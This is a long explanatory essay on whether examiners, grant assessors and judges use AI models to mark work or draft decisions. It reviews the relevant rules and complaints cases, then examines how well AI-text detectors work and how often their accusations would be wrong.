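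The word "sole" still leaves a lot of room for AI, however. Schools and colleges mark much coursework themselves, and *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from JCQ, which represents the main exam boards, lets them decide whether teachers may use AI to help. A human assessor must still review all the work in full, decide what mark it deserves whatever the tool suggests, and take responsibility for the result. The guidance doesn't say whether the assessor must settle on a mark before seeing the model's. The awarding body NCFE asks for a little more openness. Its *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* says schools and colleges don't need permission to use AI in marking, but they must inform NCFE and should tell learners.

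It is less clear what an exam board could do with its own examiners. Williamson describes possible arrangements in which a model marks first and people might then re-mark every script, re-mark only some, or just monitor the overall statistics for anything odd. Williamson says that the regulations rule out AI as a "sole or primary marker", but that how much human involvement is enough "remains a key regulatory question".

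### Universities and thesis examiners

Universities award their own degrees, so Ofqual's rules don't bind them. Jisc, which supports technology in British universities and colleges, has run a trial of AI marking in which a person had to retain oversight. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that this was harder than expected and may not save academics time in the long run. To oversee much of the marking, a person still has to read every essay properly, which is most of the work.

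Workloads push markers towards the quicker option. In *Academic judgement?*, Dickinson (2025) recalls academics complaining about workload models that allowed 15 minutes to read, mark and comment on a 2,000-word essay. At 240 words a minute, reading alone takes more than eight of those minutes.

A thesis examiner has more time and fewer candidates, but usually must write a report and may be tempted to have a model draft it. Each university sets its own rules on this. In Britain, the oral examination, or viva, offers some protection whatever the university's rules. An examiner who hasn't read the thesis will struggle to question its author for two hours, and a second examiner is there to notice. The viva tests whether the examiners know the work, though it doesn't show who wrote their reports. Many Australian universities have traditionally decided the result from written reports alone, so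 a candidate there may never meet the people who signed them.

### Grant applications

Research funders set stricter rules early on. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The Australian Research Council gave its assessors the same instruction the following month, after applicants had complained that some assessors' reports read like a chatbot's work. One report contained the words "Regenerate response", a button label on ChatGPT's website at the time. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, also told assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI.

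The funders' main reason was confidentiality, since an application contains unpublished ideas. A private model would remove that concern, as it would for draft judgments, but the applicants would still have their complaint, because they had asked for an expert's opinion.

Applicants to the Australian scheme were well placed to notice the stray button label, because the council lets them reply to assessors' reports before it decides. The NIH relies more on fellow reviewers, who discuss many of the applications as a panel and can ask one another to defend their critiques. Neither arrangement would expose an assessor who had read the application, agreed with the model's draft and deleted the button label.

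### What agreement with human marks shows

Supporters of AI marking usually point to how often its marks match those of human markers. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from the e-Assessment Association, a trade body, cites a project that achieved more than 91% agreement with moderated marks across tens of thousands of responses. The software passed the answers it was less confident about to human markers.

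That figure means little unless we know how the marks were spread. Suppose 1,000 candidates sit a pass-or-fail test, and human markers and a model each fail 100 of them. If the two agree on 910 candidates, the other 90 must be 45 whom only the humans failed and 45 whom only the model failed. So at 91% agreement, the model would pass 45 of the 100 candidates whom the humans failed.

Similar problems arise with marks out of 100. According to Student Voice AI, a commentary on the methods of a University of Cambridge study of university essays, the models in the study tended to give marks near the middle of the range. If most human marks fall between 58 and 68, a program that gives every essay 63 without reading it will be within five marks of the human mark on most essays.

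The Cambridge researchers compared the models' marks with the grades that the essays had received through ordinary moderated marking. They chose the best prompts using 20% of the essays, then tested those prompts on the whole collection, including that 20%, which probably made the results look a little better. The students had volunteered their essays, all from one discipline. When the same model marked an essay again, it usually gave a very similar mark. Many human markers are less consistent, but a model can give similar marks each time and still be wrong.

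More worryingly, the models in the study gave higher marks to longer essays with more complex vocabulary and sentences, as ThePrint's *Can AI grade better than professors?* (2026) reports. Good students often write longer and more elaborate essays, so a model that rewards length could agree with human markers quite well. The agreement would weaken once students learned that padding raises their marks. When also asked for feedback, the models wrote three to eight times as much as the original assessors, according to ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme that supported the research.

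Another study found that models tended to mark essays higher than people did. One of its researchers, William Kay of Cardiff University, concluded that models cannot yet reliably give extended written work a mark comparable to a person's, "even with extensive training" (Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*).

Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In a comment on Dickinson's article, David Palfreyman, who has written on the law of academic judgement, recalls an English court case in which markers had given the same criminal law paper everything from a fail to a first. When a model disagrees with one human marker, the human may be wrong. A fairer test would be to have several people mark each essay independently, then check whether the model disagrees with them more than they disagree with one another.

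### Students who complained

In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a business student at Northeastern University in Boston, found an instruction to ChatGPT in her lecturer's notes: "expand on all areas. Be more detailed and specific." She asked for a refund of the course fee, which was more than $8,000. Hill (2025) reported in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it* that the university refused in May. The lecturer, Rick Arrowood, admitted putting his course materials through ChatGPT and two other AI tools, and said he should have checked the results more closely. The case is often cited in arguments about AI marking, but Stapleton complained about the teaching materials and other aspects of his teaching, not about a mark.

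Hill describes a more relevant case at Southern New Hampshire University. A student she calls Marie received an A for an anthropology essay. Her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT in the comments, including the marking criteria and a request for some "really nice feedback". Marie concluded that the professor hadn't read the essay. The professor said she read all her students' essays and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. The university's rules also forbid using such tools "in place of authentic, human-centric feedback".

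The pasted exchange is good evidence that ChatGPT helped with the comments. It doesn't show who chose the A or whether the professor read the essay first. Marie had no reason to appeal the mark. She moved to another university after a second professor appeared to have used ChatGPT for feedback.

Formal complaints about markers using models are rare. In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's procedures can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA). Almost all its AI complaints came from students accused of misusing AI, according to the OIA's *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*. As with judges, though, the number of known cases is a poor guide to how many markers use models.

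In a rare exception published by the OIA in July 2025, an MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful and that a detector had labelled part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied that the marker had used AI and said markers worked from a set template. The OIA rejected the complaint (*AI and academic misconduct*, 2025). It thought the university could reasonably trust the marker's account over the detector, and noted that two people had marked the dissertation and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

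This seems right on the evidence, since feedback based on a template is likely to sound generic whoever writes it. The OIA also said that the quality of the feedback was a matter of academic judgement, a legal reason that would have applied even if the student had had better evidence.

### The academic judgement rule

The Higher Education Act 2004 stops the OIA from considering any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review* defines this as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", such as a mark, a degree class or the adequacy of feedback. The OIA can still examine whether the university followed its procedures, whether there was bias, and what the facts were.

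English courts take a similar approach. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), which Dickinson quotes, the court grouped the question of what mark a student deserves with some religious and aesthetic questions. Perlen, in *A Doctrinal Analysis of the Academic Judgment Immunity*, notes that English law gives this immunity to no other kind of university decision, yet has no single definition of it.

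The rule makes sense because judges know less than examiners about anthropology or organic chemistry, but it assumes that someone with that expertise made the decision. The US Supreme Court came close to saying so in 1985, when it upheld the University of Michigan's dismissal of Scott Ewing, a medical student who had failed an important examination. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a unanimous court that judges should respect academic decisions unless they depart so far from academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Court Curbs Second-Guessing of Faculty Rulings*).

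A student who argues that an essay deserved a higher mark will fail, but whether an examiner decided the mark at all is a question of fact, so on the OIA's own definition the rule should not block a complaint about it. Such a complaint is hard to prove, because the most obvious sign that nobody read the work is poor or generic feedback, and the rule excludes arguments that feedback is inadequate. A student would do better to point to a factual mismatch, such as comments on a chapter that the dissertation doesn't contain.

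American students face a similar difficulty. *Judicial Deference to Academic Decisions*, a review of the case law, found that courts often dismiss lawsuits over academic decisions without seeming to examine closely the institution's evidence that it used genuine professional judgement. The *Morgan* litigation left officials with much the same protection.

Candidates in England's public exams are better off, since they can ask for a review of the marking. But as Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) points out, a review is harder if a model gave the mark, because its explanation may be unreliable. The reviewer can mark the script again, but can't find out what went wrong the first time.

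### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Candidates in the European Union may also be able to rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have given university admissions as an example of a decision with a significant effect, so a mark that determines whether someone gets a degree probably counts as well.

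Article 22 applies to the decision, not the prose. If an examiner chooses the mark and a model writes the comments, the comments are ghostwritten but the decision isn't automated. If a model chooses the mark and the examiner clicks "approve", the authorities' guidance is that a token gesture isn't enough human involvement. The examiner must consider the relevant information and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

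In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the protection in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By analogy, a model's proposed mark could be the automated decision if examiners nearly always accept it. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and a university could argue that the ruling doesn't cover its own examiner working from a suggestion. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows many more automated decisions, with safeguards, and counts a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

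Both versions therefore depend on how closely somebody looked, which the candidate didn't see. Data protection law helps a little. In 2017 the same court held, in a case brought by the Irish trainee accountant Peter Nowak, that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data, which the candidate can ask to see. The same reasoning probably covers a mark that a model proposed and the institution kept. It won't help the candidate if the examiner used a private ChatGPT account and the institution holds no record.

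When examiners mark on screen, exam boards already slip in scripts with agreed marks to check their accuracy. If a model proposed the marks, a board could show examiners a deliberately wrong mark on a few of these scripts and count how many they corrected. This would show whether the examiners as a group were really deciding the marks, but not whether an examiner had read a particular candidate's script.

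## Can software tell whether a model wrote a decision?

Someone who suspects that a model wrote a particular judgment or review usually has only the text as evidence. Software can now recognise prose that a model wrote entirely by itself in answer to a simple request, and the best detectors rarely mistake ordinary human prose for it. They are much less reliable when a person and a model have both worked on a text, and almost nobody has tested them on decisions.

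### Comparing a decision with the judge's earlier ones

Stylometry, the method that Russia's linguists applied to the Yukos awards, often measures how frequently a writer uses very common words such as "the", "of" and "which". Writers need these words whatever the subject and choose them without much thought, so each writer tends to use them at a fairly steady rate.

A standard measure is Burrows's Delta, named after the literary scholar John Burrows. The analyst lists the n most common words in a collection of comparable texts, such as judgments by many judges of one court, and works out the mean and standard deviation of each word's frequency across the collection. Each word's frequency in a text then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the mean:

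z = (frequency in the text − mean frequency) ÷ standard deviation

Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, A and B, ignoring signs:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

If "the" makes up 7% of the words in the court's average judgment, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a disputed judgment at 7.5% has a z-score of 1. If the rate in the judge's earlier opinions is 6.75%, their z-score is −0.5, so the two differ by 1.5 on this word. Delta is the average of these differences over all the words compared, often 100 or more, and the analyst attributes the text to the candidate with the lowest Delta.

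Comparing a decision with its author's earlier writing works better for judges than for other decision-makers, because many judges published hundreds of pages before ChatGPT existed. The comparison also protects a judge who naturally writes like a chatbot from false suspicion, since the earlier opinions will show the same habits. Peer reviewers are usually anonymous, so only the journal or conference could collect their earlier reviews for comparison, and examiners' reports seldom leave the university.

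A judge's earlier opinions may not show the judge's own style. In chambers where clerks write the first drafts, those opinions mix the prose of several people, most of whom have since left. A high Delta shows that the new opinion differs in style from the old ones, which could mean that a new clerk drafted it, that the case was unusual, or that the judge copied from one side's submissions. To attribute the opinion to a model, the analyst would also have to show that it resembles what a model writes about similar cases, which is difficult because there are many models and each changes with every version.

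Some detectors analyze typography instead of words. A Canadian research network on synthetic content in courts supported one of them, *SurfacePrint* (2026). Its developers call it a lightweight heuristic, not a definitive tool. Typography is probably a poor clue to whether a model wrote a published judgment, because courts and law reporters impose their own formatting.

### Measuring how predictable the words are

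Text from a language model consists mostly of words that a model would predict. People use unpredictable words more often, because they choose words based on information that a model doesn't have, such as something a witness did at the hearing.

To exploit this, a detector feeds the text to a language model and records the probability pᵢ that the model gives to each word, given the words before it. For a text of N words it then calculates the perplexity:

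perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity would be 4, and at 1 in 20 it would be 20. Low perplexity is a sign that a model wrote the text. The detector GPTZero uses both perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across the text.

Perplexity depends on the request as well as the writer. When a model is asked to write about an odd subject, its words will look improbable to software that doesn't have the request. Binoculars, a free detector, compensates by comparing two models, as Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) describe in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks*. Roughly, it measures whether the text is more surprising than the second model's own predictions would be. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks whether they make it less probable. Changes to a model's text nearly always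 do, because the model had already chosen probable words, while changes to a person's text can make it more or less probable. When Pangram compared detectors for its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), DetectGPT did so badly that the company dropped it from the rest of the comparison.

A model can predict nearly every word of a famous passage that appeared many times in its training data. *Pangram is good* (2026), a blog post, reports that GPTZero has labelled the US Constitution AI-generated. A detector that relies on predictability could make the same mistake with a judgment full of quoted statutes. Plain, common vocabulary is also predictable. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a Stanford finding that detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, a group that includes many arbitrators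 and peer reviewers.

### Training software on examples

Pangram's detector, like several others, is a trained classifier. The developer collects texts that people certainly wrote, has language models write comparable ones, and trains a neural network to tell the two groups apart. The developer then looks for human texts that the network wrongly flags, adds them and similar examples to the training data, and retrains the network, a process called hard-negative mining. The network learns whatever differences help it separate the groups, without anyone having to specify them. This makes the detector accurate, but it doesn't give reasons that a litigant could challenge.

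The network gives each text a score, and somebody must decide the score above which a text counts as AI-written. The usual method is to choose a false positive rate and then find the threshold that produces it. *IdeaLens* (2026) scored 80,000 human documents and set the threshold to flag 1% of them, so the false positive rate on similar text is 1%.

A classifier's error rate is known only for the kind of writing on which somebody has measured it, and it can be very different on other text. The organisers of a hidden-phrase test, by contrast, can work out its error rate beforehand. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of passages that people had written. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, was 0.292, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Changing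 the threshold would not have fixed this. Detectors work better on English because developers have trained and tested them on far more of it, but the Esquel judgment was in Spanish, and Jeanniot's award was the subject of a case in Québec, where most judgments are in French.

### What independent tests found

The most thorough independent audit is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, in six genres: news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews, and restaurant reviews. Four language models then wrote a counterpart to each passage, with similar content and length. Jabarian and Imas ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model.

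Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three commercial detectors in June 2026, with newer models. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For some of the AI texts, Epoch gave a model a short request, such as to write a story about a lost dog. For the rest, it gave a model five passages by one of the 99 writers and asked for something new in that writer's style.

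| Detector | Human texts flagged, Jabarian and Imas | AI texts missed, Jabarian and Imas | Human texts flagged, Epoch AI | AI texts missed, short request, Epoch AI | AI texts missed, imitated style, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

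The ranges in the first two columns run from the best genre to the worst. Pangram did not flag any human writing as AI-written among the longest passages, the novels and résumés, and its few errors were mostly on short reviews. The free classifier was useless, which matters because a losing party with little money is the most likely to use a free tool.

For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best on the passages they were testing, so their figures show each detector at its best. Pangram's chosen thresholds ran from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. This range is less alarming than it looks, because many thresholds work equally well when a detector separates two groups cleanly. But thresholds matter for weaker detectors. Originality.ai flagged 0.25% of the novel excerpts in their study and, at its default setting, 10% of the fiction in Epoch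 AI's test. Epoch AI's passages were also shorter, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

Detectors had the most trouble with imitations of an author's style in scientific writing, where they missed between 24% and 29% of the AI texts. Pangram missed nearly half of the scientific passages that Google's Gemini wrote in an author's style. I expect reasoned decisions to be closer to scientific prose than to blogs in this respect, though nobody has shown this. A judge with many past opinions could naturally ask a model to "write it the way I write" without trying to hide anything. Detectors also do worse when people deliberately try to evade them.

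As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. Epoch AI's finding of no false positives in 495 passages is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or somewhat more, because five passages by one author are not independent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human and 200 AI texts perfectly, so their false positive rates could still be as high as 1.5%.

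The two leading detectors also disagree more on real articles than these tests suggest. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed. At least one detector must have been wrong, or both gave a single label to articles that a person and a model had written together. Both problems are rare in tests where every text is wholly human or wholly AI.

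Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that people who often use ChatGPT for their own writing can also identify AI text accurately. Jabarian and Imas object that nobody could hire enough such readers to screen large volumes of text, but someone contesting a single judgment needs only a few. A reader can also point to the suspicious phrases and explain under questioning why they seemed suspicious, while a software score doesn't include this explanation.

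### Pangram's own figures

Pangram says its false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 100,000 for scientific papers that it kept out of its training data. Emi compares this to the reliability of a DNA or drug test. The company's control test on ICLR reviews from 2022 produced no "fully AI-generated" labels, but its EditLens software labeled about 1 in 1,000 human reviews as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited.

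The independent tests are consistent with these figures but far too small to confirm them. By the same rule of thumb, a tester would have to run about 30,000 human texts without an error to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. Pangram has run much larger tests, but it chose the texts. Its 2024 report also gave rivals higher error rates than Jabarian and Imas later found. It put Originality.ai's false positive rate at 9.24%, for example. This doesn't show that the company cheated, because the products had changed and the texts were different.

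As a control, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays AI. They made many more errors when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use, and GPTZero's error rate rose tenfold when the researchers accepted low-confidence verdicts as well. "Mixed" is the verdict one would expect for a decision that a judge drafted and a model improved, so the detectors are least reliable on the verdict that matters most here.

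### Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

Detection works only if people and models write differently. *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, uses the size of that difference to set a limit on how well any detector can perform. It measures the difference by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap, over all possible collections of texts, between the probability that a person's text falls in the collection and the probability that a model's text does. TV is 0 if people and models are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

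A detector is a rule that puts some texts in the "AI" collection. It follows that the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If it wrongly flags a share x of human texts, it catches at most x + TV of the AI texts, and never more than all of them. AUROC equals the average share caught as x runs from 0 to 1, and averaging the bound gives:

best possible AUROC = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

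If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than chance (0.5). A detector with a false positive rate of 1% could then catch at most 11% of AI texts. As models write more like people, TV should shrink, and better software cannot make up for that.

TV grows with the amount of text the detector sees. Suppose people and models differ only in how often they use one construction, which appears in 50% of people's sentences and 60% of a model's. For a single sentence, TV is 0.1 and the detector is barely better than chance. In 100 sentences, a person would use the construction about 50 times and a model about 60, while chance moves either count by about 5, so a detector that counts uses would reach an AUROC of about 0.92. With 400 sentences, it would exceed 0.99. This calculation treats sentences as independent,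 which they aren't in real prose, so the gain is slower in practice. But judgments and awards are long, and an analyst can also pool a judge's decisions from a whole year. As with the estimates of AI text in peer reviews, pooling could show that models wrote some of the decisions without identifying which.

Both arguments are correct, and current tests suggest that the limit doesn't yet prevent detection of text that a model wrote alone. In Epoch AI's hardest category, Pangram caught 75% of the imitated scientific passages without flagging a human one. The gap between those two rates cannot exceed TV, so TV must have been around 0.75 or more for passages of only 500 words. The limit is more worrying for text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited, which may hardly differ from what the person would have written alone. Longer passages don't make such editing easier to detect if the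 model left the sentences unchanged.

### Why decisions are harder than essays

No published study appears to have validated a detector on judicial opinions, and probably none has done so on arbitral awards, most of which are confidential. The closest evidence comes from documents written by lawyers, litigants and officials.

Some evidence suggests that formal, official prose does not by itself trigger false accusations. *Pro Se Automation* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines federal lawsuits filed by people without lawyers, and The Decoder reports that the detector Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints filed before 2023. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a project that Pangram partly funded, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran the detector on 3,068 American and Chinese government documents. The share of text from 2021 flagged as AI was close to zero in all ten sources.

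These controls don't measure how many AI texts the detector misses. Pangram's *Paralegal Guide* calls detection accurate for legal text, but advises readers to treat a result as a signal, not proof. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a November 2026 summary of research on complaints filed in four state courts, reports much worse results. The researchers tested detectors on legal documents they knew a model had helped to write, taken from filings that judges had criticised for fictitious citations. Pangram and EditLens either failed to detect the AI text or needed extensive tuning. Depending on the settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County.

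Fictitious citations identify careless users, so we may learn little about careful ones from the researchers' benchmark. But their explanation of why detection is difficult also applies to decisions. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard passages, so a detector has fewer choices of wording to analyze. Commercial developers may not have trained their detectors on legal writing at all.

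Decisions have further complications of their own:

- Quotation. A judgment may consist largely of statutes, precedents and the parties' arguments. Stanford HAI estimates that AI helped to draft more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints it examined in 2026. A judge who quotes such a complaint at length puts AI text into the judgment without ever using a model, and one who copies submissions as freely as the judge in *Cojocaru* could sign a mostly AI-written judgment in the same way.
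- Formula. Judges reuse paragraphs on the burden of proof or the standard of review for years. If models have learned these paragraphs, a detector that relies on predictability may flag them.
- Several hands. A clerk, two colleagues on a panel and a translator may all have changed a judgment before anyone outside saw it. If a detector calls the result "mixed", it doesn't show which of them used a model.
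- Permitted polishing. Many rules allow a decision-maker to have a model correct the language, and detectors often can't tell this apart from drafting.

Studies disagree widely on how often detectors flag human writing that a model has polished. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled only 3.1% of polished peer reviews as AI-generated. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts of published papers that models had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15. The editing instructions, the length of the texts and the choice of threshold may all contribute to the gap between the studies, but nobody knows which result is closer to the rate for polished judgments.

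Newer software tries to report a degree of AI involvement instead of a yes or no. Pangram 4 estimates the fractions of a text that are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. To get a single verdict, IdeaLens followed Pangram's technical report and counted a text as AI if the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction was at least 0.5. Under this rule, a judgment that is AI-assisted throughout counts as AI, even if the judge wrote every paragraph first. Anyone who cites a detector against a decision-maker should therefore give the fractions as well as the verdict.

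Properly validating a detector would require opinions from before 2022, to measure false accusations, and opinions that models draft from real case files, to measure misses. It would also require edited versions of both. The older opinions would be easy to collect because they are public. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a March 2026 social media post about adding federal court opinions to a set of documents under analysis, but counting how many recent opinions a detector flags would not validate it, because nobody knows which of them a model drafted.

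### Wording and deciding

Even a perfect detector would establish only where the words came from. One judge might hear a case, settle every issue and have a model turn detailed notes into a judgment. Another might ask a model who should win, accept the answer and write the judgment without its help. A detector would flag the first judgment and clear the second, although only the second judge let a model make the decision. The Hague Court of Appeal made the same point about the evidence from Russia's linguists in the Yukos case.

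Where the AI text appears might be a little more informative. Some detectors score a document in segments, and AI text in a summary of the parties' arguments is less worrying than AI text in the explanation of why the judge disbelieved a witness. But verdicts on short passages can be unstable. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says someone accused him of using AI because Pangram had classed 300 words of an essay as 100% AI-written. When he submitted the whole essay, about 5,000 words, Pangram classed it as 100% human, and when he split the 300 words into smaller pieces, it classed those as human too. deBoer says that no model wrote any of it. This is one writer's experience, but anyone who tests each section of a judgment separately and reports the worst result risks the same mistake.

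IdeaLens is designed to detect AI ideas as well as AI wording, and one version works from an outline of the document. That would come closer to testing who did the thinking. But many of the ideas in a judgment properly come from the parties, whose lawyers may have used a model to find them, and a judge who adopts one of those arguments has still decided the case.

### Detecting a model from its scores alone

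In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) wanted to catch reviewers who take a model's scores and submit little or no text. Their software, J-Detector, therefore ignores any written reasons. It uses known biases of models to estimate, from the work and its scores, whether a person or a model gave the scores. Models tend to favour longer and more complex writing, as they did in the Cambridge essay study, and a more confident tone. J-Detector measures such features in the work and uses another model to rate its style and quality. A simple classifier then learns how scores from models and people relate to these features and ratings.

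Li and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of the software's flags that are correct with the share of model-made judgments it catches. A perfect F1 is 100, and guessing gave about 50 in these tests. The best version of J-Detector reached 98.7 on reviews from NeurIPS, where each reviewer scores a paper on several criteria, when it examined four judgments at a time. It did much worse when the scores held less information. When Li and colleagues kept only one of the five NeurIPS scores, F1 fell from 97.2 to 72.3. On comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers, F1 was 63.9 for a single judgment and 85.0 for groups of 16.

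The method also works less well when the scores could come from any of several models. On one set of ratings, F1 dropped from 99.8 with a single model to 66.9 with a mixture, although the drop was smaller for NeurIPS reviews. Larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, and so were models whose answers people rated more highly, so detection will probably get harder as models improve. The tests used only unedited model scores, whereas a reviewer or examiner might adjust a model's suggested score by a point or two.

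Unlike a text detector, this method examines the decision itself. It would suit examiners best because they produce the most data. Someone who marks 200 scripts on four criteria leaves 800 numbers to analyse, and the exam board has the scripts. A peer reviewer with five papers leaves far fewer. A judge usually leaves one outcome per case, with no scale and often only two possible values. The cases also differ so much that there may be no pattern to find.

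## How often would an accusation of ghostwriting be wrong?

In the earlier example, where models wrote 2% of rulings and the detector had a 1% false positive rate, about 35% of its accusations were wrong. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate Pangram reports for its detector, about 0.5% would be wrong.

If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and s the share of AI texts that the detector catches, then:

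share of accusations that are wrong = (1 − b)f ÷ ((1 − b)f + bs)

For a detector that catches 90% of AI texts, this gives:

| Base rate | Wrong accusations at f = 1% | At f = 0.1% | At f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 85% | 36% | 5% |
| 2% | 35% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Nobody knows which row applies to judges. Pangram's estimate of 21% for the ICLR 2026 reviews is close to the bottom row, so a flag on one of those reviews is more likely to be correct than a flag on a ruling from a court where few judges draft with models. Missed AI texts also make accusations less reliable. If the detector caught only half of the AI rulings, perhaps because judges had edited them, the 35% would rise to nearly 50%.

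Complainants can unintentionally raise the error rate by running a ruling through several detectors and reporting only the one that flagged it. Three detectors that each have a 1% false positive rate may together wrongly flag up to 3% of human-written rulings.

### Repeated flags against one writer

If a judge writes 200 rulings a year without any help from a model, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 2%. But a court with 100 such judges issues 20,000 rulings a year, so even the better detector would have about an 86% chance of falsely flagging at least one ruling there.

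These figures hold only if the detector's errors are independent. For a single writer they aren't, because a judge keeps the same habits of style and reuses the same standard paragraphs. In the extreme case, a 1% false positive rate could mean that the detector flags every ruling by one judge in a hundred and none by the others. A judge picked at random would then have a 1% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, rather than 87%, but a judge who was falsely flagged would be flagged for all 200 rulings.

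If a detector flags 20 of one judge's rulings in a year, when chance alone would produce about two flags, it might be repeatedly mistaking the judge's own style for a language model's. Running the same detector on rulings that the judge published before ChatGPT would test this. If it flags a tenth of those too, the new flags are very weak evidence of ghostwriting. If it flags none of 200 old rulings, the judge's own false positive rate is probably below 1.5%, or three rulings a year. The judge's style would then be an unlikely explanation for 20 flags, though a change of clerk might still explain them.

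ICML's hidden-phrase test avoids this problem because it ignores style.

### Who gets accused

A 2023 Stanford study, the best-known evidence of bias, found that detectors disproportionately flagged non-native English speakers. The leading commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then, but it is not clear that they have solved this problem. Epoch AI's human texts, for example, came from established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, so they are a poor guide to how detectors would treat an arbitrator writing in a third language. A low average false positive rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If second-language writers make up 5% of a sample, and a detector flags 10% of them and nobody else, its overall false positive rate is only 0.5%. One public detector's failure on Kazakh shows how bad the results can be for writers the developers did not have in mind.

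Universities have used detectors on a much larger scale than courts or journals have, mostly against students. Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university used Turnitin's AI detector, which highlighted 84% of one paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the essay again without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript said "results withheld" in the meantime, and she believes she missed out on a graduate job because of this.

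Officials also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the reported figures "substantially overstated". She said the university dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. But documents that Bergin's colleagues obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the score alone.

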